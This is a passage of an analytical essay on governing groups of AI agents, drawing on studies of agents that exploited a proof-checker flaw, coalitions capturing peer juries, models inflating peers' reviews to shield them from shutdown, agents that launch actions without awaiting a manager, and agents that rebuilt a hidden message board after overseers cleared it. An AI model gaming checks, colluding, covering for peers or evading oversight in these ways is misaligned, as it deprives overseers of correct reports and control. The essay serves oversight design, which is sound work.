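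The whistleblowers used every channel they had. Prover-beta audited the library, warned three peers privately, filed complaints and stopped working in protest. Prover-rho reproduced the flaw in a test file but declined to exploit it, posted a public warning and quit. Others demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed repairs to the checker.

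Paglieri and colleagues report that the same split recurred in independent runs, so it was not a one-off. The 24% is still an unreliable guide to how often agents would object elsewhere. Prover-phi guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems to test whether agents would cheat, and an agent that suspects a test may object more readily.

### Why the protests changed nothing

The group had no way to carry out the last three steps. The agents thought the complaints channel reached the organisers, but nobody read it until the run ended. No agent could dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author. Paglieri and colleagues call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity".

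The protests also put little pressure on the cheats. A boycott works when the other side needs the boycotters, and the cheats needed nothing from the honest agents. An honest agent that stopped work left them with one fewer competitor. Even an attentive organiser would have had less than half an hour to read the complaints, check them and halt the run.

One response is to fix the checker. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service for Lean proofs that uses a stricter one. A separate verifier builds the original problem and the submitted proof in isolation from each other, and confirms that the theorem and every definition it uses are the same in both. It rejects proofs with gaps or unapproved assumptions, then rechecks the proof with Lean's core. A checker like this should have stopped the fraud at the first attempt, which is better than punishing it afterwards.

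Paglieri and colleagues don't think fixing flaws is enough, because agents will look for the next one and can search faster than people can make repairs. They draw on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources, and recommend penalties that grow with repeated offences, procedures for settling disputes, and giving agents a say in making the rules. Both responses seem right. Designers should fix every flaw that people have found, and peer enforcement helps with those that only an agent has found so far.

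The case study also supports open communication. The exploit spread through the library, but the library also let honest agents see the fraud. The Next Web infers that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. This is slightly overstated, because although Prover-theta would still have cheated, without the library each of the other agents would have had to find the flaw alone or hear of it some other way.

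*When Transparency Backfires* (2026) studies groups in which an adversary can corrupt the AI monitors. Full disclosure of what the monitors did, including whom they punished, increased the group's losses, because agents could also see who had misbehaved and where oversight had failed. Honest agents can use an open record to learn about fraud, but other agents can use it to judge whether they would benefit from committing fraud, so an open record works best when a visible penalty follows quickly.

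### Adding juries

In a second paper, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December 2026, Google DeepMind tested agents that could act on what they saw. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the study again used 100 agents and 71 conjectures in Lean, with most of the agents running on two Gemini 4 models. More than 200 simulations covered 37 conditions. Juries decided on sanctions, which included retracting a proof and expelling an agent.

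Without the governance mechanisms, 44 to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent, including 34 of 71 (48%) in the September run. With them, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender, and no honest agent received a sanction. Nobody had specifically told the agents to monitor one another.

This is strong evidence that the September whistleblowers lacked power more than motive. The comparison between conditions matters more than the comparison with September, because the underlying models had also changed. The 200 simulations were spread over 37 conditions, so each condition had only five or six runs on average. A mechanism that fails in one run out of ten would still have a 59% chance of no failures in five runs. The mechanisms could therefore still fail sometimes despite their perfect record, and they did fail when the dishonest agents organised.

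### How a coalition captures a jury

A dishonest coalition of about half the agents could take over the peer juries and use them to expel honest agents. If juries are small, a much smaller coalition could do the same. EconoTimes does not report how large the juries were or how they were chosen, so the following is a simple model, not a reconstruction of the experiment.

Suppose a program draws five jurors at random, a simple majority decides, and a share $d$ of the agents is dishonest. The chance that at least three of the jurors are dishonest is

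$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,d^k(1-d)^{5-k}.$$

With $d = 0.3$, the chances of exactly three, four and five dishonest jurors are 13.2%, 2.8% and 0.2%, which add up to 16.3% before rounding. The table also shows what happens if a conviction needs four votes out of five. Its figures hold if dishonest jurors always vote together and honest jurors always reach the right verdict.

| Dishonest agents | Dishonest majority on the jury | Coalition can convict an innocent agent if four votes are needed | Coalition can protect a guilty agent if four votes are needed |
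|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 3.1% | 47.2% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 18.8% | 81.3% |

Requiring four votes protects innocent agents but makes it much easier for the coalition to protect its members, because two jurors can then block a conviction. A group might reasonably use different thresholds for different sanctions, such as three votes to retract a proof, which it can restore later, and four to expel an agent.

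Larger juries protect against a coalition only if honest agents are in the majority. When juries decide by simple majority, a coalition of 30% of the agents controls 16.3% of juries of five but 7.8% of juries of eleven. At 50%, jury size makes no difference. At 60%, larger juries help the coalition, which controls 68% of juries of five and 75% of juries of eleven.

The coalition can also bring repeated charges until one succeeds. If it has 30% of the agents and brings ten charges against one honest agent, each before a new jury of five, it has an 83% chance of winning at least one. A group that draws juries at random therefore needs a rule against repeating a charge without new evidence.

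When the coalition makes up exactly half of the agents, juries with honest majorities are as common as those with dishonest ones, so random jury selection doesn't explain why the coalition would have an advantage. A plausible reason is that honest agents accuse only those they believe guilty, whereas the coalition can accuse anybody. Early successes then help it win later cases. If a coalition of 50 expels ten of the 50 honest agents without losing a member, it has 56% of the remaining agents and controls 60% of juries.

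### Peer, independent and police juries

EconoTimes reports that independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeovers better than ordinary peer juries, but it doesn't say how much better or exactly how each type worked. If the words have their usual meanings, peer jurors are ordinary members who also do the group's work, independent jurors come from outside the group, and police jurors are members with a standing duty to enforce the rules. If the independent jurors do come from outside, some of their resistance follows from the design, because a coalition of members can't hold seats that are closed to members.

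A permanent panel of police agents moves the problem to whoever chooses its members. Suppose a program picks five police agents at random from a group in which 30% are dishonest and vote together. The dishonest agents have a 16.3% chance of getting a majority, the same as on any random jury of five, but if they get one, they control every later case. If the program draws a new jury for each case, they control about one case in six. A permanent panel is safer only if somebody selects its members carefully or can replace them.

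The simplest independent judge is a single arbiter agent, like the one in Anthropic's search for software flaws. A single arbiter suits a company that owns all the agents. Companies that share a platform would first have to agree on who supplies the arbiter, and the cheating host in the simulated town showed the risk of letting one party control the court.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) warns against assuming that principles from human institutions will work for AI agents. It suggests testing those principles on populations of agents that differ only in their rules. The 37 conditions appear to be an experiment of this kind. A natural next test would vary the coalition's share in small steps for each type of jury, since a result at about one half doesn't show how the juries perform at 30%.

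### When no program can settle the case

Jurors in the Lean experiments had an unusual advantage because software can check whether a proof is valid. An honest juror therefore needn't trust the accuser or the accused, and the evidence is a file that all the jurors can read. The September exploit shows that someone still has to make sure the software is checking the right statement, but that question also has a definite answer.

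Any reviewer can confirm some of the charges on the company website, such as a charge that an agent said it ran the tests when the log shows that it didn't. Other charges depend on judgement, such as a charge that an agent's warning was careless or that its summary of a discussion misled the group. Juries will make mistakes on these charges even if every juror is honest.

Even a jury with low error rates can make many wrongful judgments when most of the work it examines is honest. Suppose it examines 100 pieces of work, of which five are dishonest, and condemns 90% of dishonest work and 5% of honest work. On average, it condemns 4.5 dishonest pieces and 4.75 honest ones, so more than half of the work it condemns is honest. Hearing only cases with some initial evidence would lower that proportion, because a larger share of the work examined would be dishonest.

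The closest evidence on how well AI judges do without a checker comes from scientific peer review. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues in which eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. Even combined, the eight models' reviews missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

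Letting the models read one another's reviews brought their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ones. The study also tested nine AI systems as final judges. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they relied on AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they relied on human reviews. A jury can therefore repeat mistakes in the evidence it reads, even when its verdict is unanimous. These figures don't give an error rate for juries, because they measure agreement with people, who can also be wrong, and concern the quality of work rather than misconduct.

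Some disputes are easier to settle if an agent says in advance what would prove it wrong. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) describes AITRAP, a long-running society of language-model agents with a public record that no agent can alter. An agent can register a claim about a pattern it has observed, and others can challenge it under fixed rules, with something of value at stake. In the case the paper follows, the challenge ended when the claim's author refuted its own claim by carrying out a clause it had registered beforehand.

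The author of the website change could similarly agree to withdraw it if any removed employee opens a confidential page within a month. Instead of arguing about whether the change is safe, the agents could then check the access log. A single case shows that an agent can honour such a commitment, but not how often agents do. The method also can't settle whether faster pages are worth the risk, because no later event would show that.

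### False accusations and retaliation

A system that makes reporting easy will attract false reports, whether from mistakes or malice. One safeguard is to make the accuser risk something. If an accuser gains $b$ when a jury upholds its report and loses $d$ when the jury rejects it, and it believes the report will succeed with probability $q$, reporting pays only if

$$qb > (1-q)d, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{d}{b+d}.$$

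With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 3, an accuser has to be more than 75% confident to expect a gain. This deters casual accusations, but it also discourages agents from reporting reasonable suspicions they can't yet prove. The group can reduce this problem by letting agents request an investigation without risking a penalty. If a coalition controls the jury, however, the same rule rewards the coalition's false accusations and penalizes honest accusers.

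Honest reporters may also face revenge, as they did in the town that Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt. In a system with juries, an accused agent can also take revenge by charging its accuser and letting the group impose the penalty. Judges should therefore decide the original charge first and be sceptical of charges brought soon after it.

Anonymous reporting protects the accuser from revenge, and it has little downside when the report includes evidence that anyone can check. Prover-rho's test file would have been equally convincing from an unknown sender. If a report depends on what one agent says it saw, the jury needs to know who that agent is, what record it has and whether it would gain from the conviction. A compromise is to reveal the accuser's identity only to the jury.

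Sanctions can also fail to reach whoever was responsible, because an owner whose agent is expelled may return under another name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each agent to an identified legal person and making its authority revocable. If the registry were reliable, a group that admitted only registered agents could at least tell when an expelled agent's owner came back.

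### Judges that share the accused's model

Agents that run on the same model may be too lenient towards one another, or may fail to see one another's mistakes. The September run is evidence against automatic leniency, because the whistleblowers ran on the same model as the cheats they denounced. Their different personas and what each happened to read were enough to put them on opposite sides.

How leniently an AI agent judges another may depend on the penalty. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports on researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz who tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The findings suggest that an AI manager may inflate its assessment of another agent if it thinks a bad review could get that agent shut down. Dawn Song, the study's lead author, argues that this defeats the purpose of having one AI monitor another.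 Some critics think the result is due more to how the researchers set up the experiment, according to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026).

The juries in Google DeepMind's second study did expel offenders, so agents are not always reluctant to punish. To guard against such reluctance, a group could separate the verdict from the penalty. Jurors would decide only whether a proof is valid or a log is false, and a program would apply a fixed sanction. Jurors would then have less reason to think about what will happen to the accused.

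This does not correct blind spots that jurors share. If every copy of a model overlooks what happens when an employee loses access, five honest jurors running on that model will acquit an agent that exposed confidential pages, and they may convict the agent that complained. Drawing a new jury doesn't help either. Random selection protects against a coalition because agents outside it differ from its members, but every jury of copies has the same blind spot. At least some jurors should run on other models, and every juror should be able to run its own tests.

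The same applies to appeals. A second panel of copies will probably repeat the first panel's mistake, and a different panel can also overturn verdicts that were right. If the first judges are right with probability $a$, and the appeal judges correct a share $c$ of wrong verdicts but reverse a share $k$ of right ones, appeals improve accuracy only if

$$(1-a)\,c > a\,k.$$

Suppose the first jury is right 90% of the time, and the appeal judges correct 60% of its errors but reverse 10% of its correct verdicts. If they review every case, accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) finds that the balance between fixing wrong decisions and spoiling correct ones varied widely across two models and two artificial tasks. Giving reviewers an explicit menu of actions stopped one of the models from spoiling correct decisions, but also from making useful corrections.

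Appeal judges do less harm if they can overturn a verdict only for a stated reason, such as new evidence, a check that the first jury failed to run, or a juror with an interest in the outcome. A group can also suspend an agent's access during its appeal instead of expelling it immediately. This stops further damage without making a mistaken verdict permanent.

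## Human authority over what a group of agents decides

The owner of a group of agents has to decide when a person should take over, however well the group votes, deliberates and polices itself. That depends on whether the group is probably right, whether it is entitled to decide, and who answers for the result. A group can be right about something it isn't entitled to decide. For example, the five agents that maintain the company website might be right that storing access rights for ten minutes carries little risk. But only the company that holds medical records can accept that risk for its patients, and the patients will complain to that company if a page leaks.

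### Acting only when the record supports it

Past cases can help an owner judge whether a group is probably right. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, use them to decide when a group may act alone. The user first sets a budget β, the largest acceptable share of all cases in which the group acts and is wrong. The agents then discuss a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, a program does the following:

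1. It reduces the discussion to two numbers: the average probability the agents give to the leading answer, and that answer's lead over the runner-up.
2. It finds the $k$ past cases that looked most similar at the same stage, and calculates the share $\hat q$ in which the leading answer was right.
3. It subtracts an allowance $b$ for differences between those cases and the new one, and another for luck in the sample. This gives a lower bound on the chance that the answer is right.
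4. If the bound is at least $1-\alpha$, the group acts. Otherwise it discusses for another round, and after the last round it passes the case to a person.

The program tries three values of $k$ (128, 256 and 512) and keeps the highest bound. With four rounds, each bound is

$$L = \hat q - b - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(12/\delta)}{2k}}.$$

The budget covers three sources of error, $\beta = \delta + \alpha + \varepsilon$. The first, δ, is the chance that an unlucky sample makes a bound too high. The second, α, is the risk of error that remains when the bound is correct. The third, ε, allows for information lost in reducing a discussion to two numbers. Wang and colleagues set δ at 0.03 and ε at 0.02, which leaves $\alpha = \beta - 0.05$.

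Suppose the leading answer was right in 97% of the 512 most similar cases, and $b$ is 0.03. The allowance for luck is 0.076, so the bound is about 0.86. The group acts if the budget is 20%, which sets the threshold at 0.85, but a person decides if the budget is 15%, which raises the threshold to 0.90.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on groups of three different models. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the group acted, with its accuracy on those questions in brackets.

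| Test | Budget 15% | Budget 20% | Budget 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 74.9 (98.5) | 80.3 (97.5) | 84.0 (96.7) |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 29.8 (98.0) | 48.8 (96.8) | 64.1 (95.2) |
| ARC (school science) | 0 | 74.4 (96.9) | 97.3 (96.1) |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0 | 0 | 22.2 (89.5) |
| GPQA and MuSR | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method is very cautious. On ARC, it passed every question to a person, even though the group's answers were wrong only about 5% of the time, well within a 15% error budget.

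The paper's main results use a separate budget for each test, from 22% to 77%. On the four tests where the method worked best, it used only 9 to 12% of the budget. Each of these budgets was larger than the group's overall error rate, so the method's accuracy on the questions it did answer, 89 to 97%, is more informative than its budget use. A simple confidence threshold, tuned to act equally often, was about as accurate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say the benefit of their method is that a user can set the budget in advance instead of searching for a threshold on each task.

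The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Average accuracy can also be high even when accuracy in one subject is low. When Wang and colleagues split MMLU-Pro by subject, accuracy on the questions the group acted on was 97% in physics but 73% in law. Part of the gap arose because they scaled each subject's budget to its error rate, which gave law a much looser budget.

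A shared blind spot is more dangerous, because the two numbers measure only how strongly the agents agree. Suppose most past changes to the website concerned page layout, and confident agreement on them was nearly always right. If all the agents overlook what happens when an employee loses access, they will agree just as confidently on a change to access rights, and the program will let it through. The owner could keep separate records for each kind of change, but the method needs many past cases. On MMLU-Pro with a 15% budget, cutting the past cases from 5,319 to 1,329 reduced the share of questions the group acted on from 26.8% to 0.1%.

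### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Passing a case to a person helps only if the agents wait for the answer. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible.

They start with a single agent that can act at once, wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. Acting has a value $u$, which the human knows and the agent doesn't. The human usually approves good actions but sometimes errs, and approves with probability $1/(1+e^{-u/\theta})$, where a larger θ means more errors. If the agent's estimate of $u$ follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait when

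$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\theta}.$$

An agent that is unsure whether an action is harmful waits for the human, who may stop the action if it is. The more confident the agent is that the action is good, the more weight it gives to the risk that the human will stop it by mistake.

Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so their joint value is $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and θ both equal to 1. The table gives the value each agent expects, with Agent 1's first.

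| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other campaign is scrapped, each agent prefers to ask (0.49 against 0.48), so each is corrigible alone. But if Agent 2 launches, Agent 1 does better by launching too, because the manager might otherwise run only campaign 2, which Agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 has the same reason to launch if Agent 1 does. The only stable outcome is that both launch without asking, even though each expects a better result if both ask.

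Whether this happens depends on how much value an agent's action adds when the other agent also acts. For Agent 1, the added value is the joint value minus $u_2$, or $0.4(u_1 - u_2)$. Its mean is 0.38 and its variance is 0.32, so by the rule above Agent 1 would wait only if the mean were at most 0.16. If the values of the two actions add up, the value each action adds doesn't depend on the other agent, and a group of any size is corrigible exactly when all its members are. Small departures from additivity can break this equivalence. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.40 from its own campaign is corrigible alone but won't wait once the other has launched.

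Agrawal and colleagues did not test language models. Their agents choose simultaneously and cannot talk, though talking might help them agree to wait. The result also depends on the agents expecting the manager to make mistakes. If they thought the manager never made any, asking would always be at least as good as launching.

The agents in the model can override the manager. An owner can prevent this by giving only the manager's account the power to start a campaign. The result therefore supports enforcing approval in software instead of relying on each agent to wait.

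Agents may also go uncorrected for simpler reasons. Anderson reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one agent cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. OpenAI cleared the agents' hidden message board without realizing what it was, and the agents later set up another.

### Agents that deliberate on behalf of people

A group of agents may be accurate and obedient but still have no right to decide for the people affected. One proposal is to give each person an agent that represents them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that does this.

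Each agent first interviews its user and records their views in a text file that serves as its memory. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through open deliberations, joins those it judges it has enough information about, and writes an opinion on the user's behalf. The user can also send it to a particular deliberation, and it then interviews them on that topic before taking part.

Agents can propose statements for the whole group to adopt, and every agent ranks all of them. The Schulze method then picks the winner by comparing the statements in pairs and resolving any cycles by the strength of the majorities. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and proposals at any time, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows each user the recent action that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

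By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions across 140 deliberations. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. This suggests that the agents were partly expressing the model's views instead of their users'. But there were only 33 interview-based opinions, and the interviewed users may have held more varied views. A better test would be to ask users whether they recognise the opinions as their own.

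Low and colleagues also compared ways of producing the group's statement in ten deliberations. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents' users by comparing it with a statement a single model wrote from all the opinions. The two models also rated how easy each statement was to act on, from 1 to 5.

| Method | Preferred as more representative (GPT judge, Claude judge) | Ease of acting on it (GPT judge, Claude judge) |
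|---|---|---|
| One model, ordinary prompt | 50%, 50% (by definition) | 1.8, 1.4 |
| One model, told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| Habermolt's agents | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |

Low and colleagues conclude that representative statements tend to be vague, and that agents do not recognise specific statements as their own. The GPT judge's results support this, but the Claude judge rated the specific statements almost as representative as Habermolt's. Because the judges disagree so much, the size of the trade-off between representativeness and specificity is uncertain.

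Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions or may never have looked at them. Correcting an agent's memory doesn't change its past opinions, so an agent that submits many opinions can have many on record that its user would reject.

### The case for delegation, and the objections

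Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, argue that people without an AI representative often have no voice at all. A tenants' committee may decide on a rent increase while most tenants are absent, and a citizens' assembly has room for only a few dozen people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes the difficulty as a conflict between broad participation, meaningful discussion and political equality. An agent could take part in far more decisions than its user has time for, and the user can correct it, unlike a simulation built from survey data.

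One objection is that the interview can shape the views it is supposed to record. Low and Duys give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent will lean towards a ban if asked about children's mental health, but may lean against it if asked whether the state should control what teenagers do online. People can also manipulate the result by sending several agents or making their agent take a more extreme position than they hold.

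Another objection is that people learn from arguing with one another, and lose that chance if they send an agent instead. Communications of the ACM published a similar critique of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for groups of people to agree on. According to the critique, searching for statements people will accept leaves out the direct and sometimes uncomfortable contact that builds mutual respect. The objection is stronger against Habermolt, where people need not take part at all, but weaker if they would not have taken part anyway.

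Consent is a more basic problem. Low and Duys acknowledge that predicting what people would prefer is very different from having their permission to act for them. Someone who joins Habermolt agrees to have a representative, but not to each position the agent takes. So few users revise their agents' opinions that not revising them is poor evidence of approval. A platform could treat opinions as provisional until the user confirms them. This would probably leave few confirmed opinions, but it would show how many people had taken part themselves. Until users confirm their agents' opinions, such a group is better suited to advising human decision-makers than to making binding decisions.

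### Who answers for the result

Current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but they can't establish who is legally responsible for the action and must pay for any harm it causes. Blycha and colleagues call this a "legal attribution gap". Responsibility is harder to establish when agents from several companies contribute to one decision.

Courts have rejected the idea that the agent itself is responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, despite the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha and colleagues argue that an agent's unpredictability doesn't excuse its deployer either, because liability generally depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and deployers know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. A lawsuit that California filed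 against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 may clarify what precautions developers must take. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) presents a theorem that, above a certain level of combined autonomy, no division of responsibility meets all four of its requirements. These are that only those who helped cause the outcome bear responsibility, nobody's share exceeds a score for how much they could know about the outcome, each share is meaningful, and the shares add up to the whole.

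Suppose three participants have scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and each score caps the share of responsibility that participant can bear. Dividing responsibility in proportion to the scores gives them 42%, 33% and 25%, all within their limits. If each has a score of only 0.2, together they can bear at most 60%, and nobody is responsible for the remaining 40%.

A legal system can avoid this gap through strict liability, which drops the second requirement and makes whoever deploys the agents pay for the harm even if they could not have foreseen it. Blycha and colleagues say it is an open question whether strict liability should apply to the person responsible for a group's orchestrator. They warn that it would discourage the use of agents unless companies had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Even so, naming one responsible person in advance is simpler than dividing the blame later.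 That person also needs the power to stop the group, or they will be held responsible for decisions they could not prevent.

### Decisions that nobody can reverse

Questions of human authority matter most when an action is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of some medical records. The agents' owner can require all the agents to agree, impose a delay, let a person veto the action, or leave the decision to a person.

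| Safeguard | Cost in speed | Cost in human attention | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity among agents | Waits for the slowest agent, and may end in deadlock | None until there is a deadlock | Agents can share a mistake |
| Delay | The same wait for every action | None by itself | Achieves nothing unless somebody checks |
| Human veto | Long enough for a person to respond | Somebody must watch every proposal | Silence lets the action through |
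| Human decision | Waits until a person is free | Somebody must judge every proposal | Good actions queue, and tired reviewers may approve without looking |

Unanimity gives every agent a veto. If each of five agents wrongly objects to 5% of good actions, independently of the others, the group blocks 23% of them. Unanimity also offers limited protection against errors. In Wang and colleagues' tests on MMLU-Pro, the three agents reached unanimity on 94.5% of questions, but their answers were wrong on 15.5% of all questions. Even if they got every question without unanimity wrong, roughly a tenth of their unanimous answers were also wrong.

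Deadlock can itself be harmful. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (Ko and Jin, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which AI-equipped household objects together notice signs of bullying and depression in a teenager. If the objects can't agree, the teenager gets no help, but if they raise false alarms, the family stops trusting them. Such a group needs a default for when it can't agree, preferably a mild one such as asking a person to look.

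A veto works best with a delay, because vetoing an irreversible action is useless once the action is complete. If the person does nothing, an action subject to veto goes ahead, whereas one that needs a human decision waits. Suppose agents propose 100 deletions a day, and the person responsible has time to check 20 at random and recognises 80% of the harmful ones. With a veto, 84% of harmful deletions go ahead, because most are never checked. If each deletion needs approval, only 4% of harmful ones go ahead, but the 80 unchecked proposals have to wait. At three minutes each, checking all 100 would take five hours a day.

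The owner can save much of that time by making actions reversible. If the software hides deleted records for thirty days before erasing them, a person can restore any that are still needed, and only the final erasure needs approval. Act-or-defer can select which routine changes a person should see, but it is poorly suited to irreversible ones because its budget counts a wrong page layout and a lost medical archive as one error each. The owner should therefore list the actions that always need a person's approval, however confident the agents are, and withhold the credentials for those actions from the agents.
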